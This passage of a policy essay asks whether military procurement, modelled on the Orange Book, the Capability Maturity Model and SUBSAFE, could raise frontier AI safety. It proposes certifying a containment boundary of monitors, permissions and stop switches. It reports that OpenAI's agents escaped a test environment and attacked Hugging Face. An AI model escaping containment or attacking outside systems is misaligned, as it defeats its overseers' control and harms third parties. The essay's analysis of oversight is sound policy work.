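The Orange Book, formally the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, set grades for computers from D, for minimal protection, to A1. A machine graded C2 had to identify each user, control access to files, record security events and clear memory before another user could read it. An A1 machine needed a mathematical specification of its design and proof that the design met it. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, evaluated commercial products against these criteria.

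The standard spread some useful features, but much less strong evidence that they worked. Computer makers added the C2 features because many customers could use them. Microsoft's Windows NT earned a C2 rating in 1995, though evaluators had tested it without a network connection. The higher grades attracted few products. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s developing a system intended for A1, then canceled it in 1990 because too few customers wanted it. Evaluations could take years, and by the end a company might be selling a newer version. Agencies also often bought unrated products, which gave companies less reason to wait for a rating.

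The **Capability Maturity Model** rated the organization that made the products, which avoided the problem of products changing. The Software Engineering Institute, a research center funded by the Department of Defense, developed it after the Air Force asked for a way to judge software contractors. At level 1, projects depended on the skill and effort of individuals. At level 3, the whole organization followed a defined process, and at level 5 it used measurements to keep improving. In 1999 the department began to expect level 3 or an equivalent from contractors on its largest software programs.

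Private companies adopted the model even when they had no military customers. Indian outsourcing companies, for example, used high ratings to reassure foreign buyers who couldn't inspect their work. But a high rating didn't prove that a particular program was good, and a company could earn its rating with one team and assign the contract to another.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions for success?

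The successful cases had an influential buyer, a design stable enough to test, visible failures, and someone with the authority to stop the work. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

The Pentagon provides a tiny share of the leading labs' revenue. It had more power as a buyer of integrated circuits in the mid-1960s, when it was the largest customer, and of nuclear submarines, for which it was the only American customer. The Capability Maturity Model suggests that the Pentagon could still spread a standard by writing one that private customers also want. About 250 companies each spent at least $10 million with Anthropic in the year to September, according to Financial Express. Together they spent at least $2.5 billion, 25 times the yearly ceiling of the Pentagon's award. If banks and hospitals began to ask for the evidence that military testers collect, a lab would have a strong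 reason to produce it for its public models. These customers are more likely to ask if the results are public and easy to compare.

A bigger difficulty is that frontier models don't have a stable design. SUBSAFE's rules changed 37 times in eleven years, but the Navy could apply them to a hull that stayed in service for decades. A lab may replace its model within months, so slow evaluators will certify a product that nobody uses any more, as with the Orange Book.

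SUBSAFE also depends on a boundary around the parts that keep water out or help the submarine resurface. Engineers list these parts, and whenever workers open one, they have to restore it to a certified condition and sign for it. Engineers can draw a similar boundary around a language model, though not inside it, because training can change the model's behavior in unexpected places. The boundary could include the network controls that keep an agent in its test environment, the agent's monitor, the permissions that limit what it can do, and the switch that stops it. These are mostly conventional software, and they change less often than the model.

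A containment program modeled on SUBSAFE would require a lab to certify the containment boundary before running a powerful agent, and again after any work on the boundary. This would address a kind of failure that has already happened, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The requirement would also be hard to confine to military work, because labs often train and test their public and military models on the same systems.

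Visible failures matter because they give people evidence and a reason to act. After the Thresher sank, the Navy restricted how deep all its submarines could dive, and it makes its submarine engineers watch a video about the Thresher every year. AI failures on public networks can be visible too, but military ones usually aren't. The Intercept reported that Amodei told Bloomberg he didn't know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike on the Iranian girls' school. Without knowing whether Claude contributed to the mistake, Anthropic couldn't use it to fix its public models.

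Perhaps the most important condition is **an enforcer who can say no**. The Navy official who certifies a submarine can keep it in port. No office at the Pentagon clearly has that authority over a frontier model's behavior. The Responsible AI Division warned about Grok but apparently couldn't block its purchase, and the department's 30-day target makes any refusal difficult. The Thresher's inspectors were similarly limited, because they could check joints only if the ship still left on time.

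Congress could create this authority without making the military a larger customer. An official who rejected a model would stop the military from using it, but the public version would stay on sale. Civilian practice would change only if other customers noticed the rejection or the lab decided to fix the fault in every version.

### What have the labs changed since they took defense work?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each loosened an important policy since the start of 2024, but the dates don't show that military contracts caused the changes.

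OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, eighteen months before its Pentagon award. It kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. The company said it wanted simpler rules that were easy to apply, and that some national security work, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency protect widely used software, fitted its mission. The award can't have caused the earlier decision, but OpenAI may well have expected such contracts, since the change made military work easier to accept.

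Thousands of Google's employees protested in 2018 against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. In response, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025, five months before its award. Its executives said that global competition over AI had grown and that democracies should lead its development, with companies and governments working together. That is closer to a military reason than OpenAI's, though the executives referred to national strategy and not to any particular customer.

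Both changes widened what customers may do. Neither necessarily changed how the companies test their models or which harmful requests the models refuse.

Anthropic's change affected safety practice more directly. On 24 February 2026 it put into effect a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of more capable models. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It also promised regular risk reports and public plans for improving safety.

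Competition with other labs explains the rewrite better than Hegseth's ultimatum to Amodei about military use, which came on the same day. A rewrite of that size takes much longer than a day, and Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand two days later. If the company had weakened its policy to please the Pentagon, it would be strange for it to then risk a ban over two contract terms. The military could add to the competition between labs by rewarding whoever delivers new models fastest, but there is no public evidence that it influenced this decision.

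The closest example of a safety practice credited to the defense customer comes from OpenAI. When the company agreed in February to put its models on classified networks, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would build technical safeguards "which the DoW also wanted", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*. According to OpenAI's own account, reported in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*, the models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates and can update classifiers, programs that check for forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearances support the government, and safety and alignment researchers help with oversight.

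Altman had an obvious interest in describing the deal this way, hours after the government had banned a competitor for insisting on limits. The safeguards also apply to the classified service, and OpenAI didn't claim that the military had improved its public models. It already used classifiers in its public services, so commercial practice may have influenced military practice more than the reverse. The contract documents contain a section on "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section.

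It is also unclear how much of this arrangement survives. OpenAI said it kept "full discretion" over its safeguards. But NSPM-11, signed four months later, includes a supplier clause that might require the government's approval for classifier updates that make the model refuse more requests.

OpenAI's own incidents have had a much clearer effect on its public models. The company paused some of its most advanced training after the Hugging Face attack and later withdrew the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed its safety standards, according to Business Today. Both decisions came after OpenAI saw its models misbehave, and no known military requirement played a part.

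### What do civil law and voluntary audits already require?

Civil rules already apply to the public models, which military contracts mostly don't cover. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, fifteen times the yearly ceiling of the Pentagon's award.

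| Source | What the lab must do | Can anyone stop the model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents | Yes, the Commission can order a model's restriction or withdrawal, but it doesn't approve models before release |
| California's frontier AI law | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents | Not through this law, which relies on fines |
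| White House accord of September 2026 | Have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No, because it is voluntary |
| A military requirement modeled on SUBSAFE | Prove, to independent testers, that the model does a defined job safely | Yes, but only for military use |

New York will add its own duties for frontier developers in January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. That could give evaluators much better access than they get from testing a finished product, but the access is voluntary, so the companies could withdraw it.

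Most of these rules let the lab decide how much risk is acceptable. A lab can comply with California's law by publishing a framework with few numbers and then following it. A military requirement could add a pass mark set by someone outside the lab, tests against a determined enemy, and an official who can refuse the product. The brigade's supply model, for example, might have to complete 299 new scenarios without producing a dangerous plan, as scored by people who don't work for the lab.

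The same evidence could help civilian regulators. If military testers found that forged documents often misled a model, a hospital using that model and the officials who enforce the AI Act would want to know. The department could give them an unclassified account of the fault and the lab's repair without revealing how the Army plans its convoys. If it classified the whole report, the hospital would have to wait for the lab to disclose the fault or discover it from its own patients' records.
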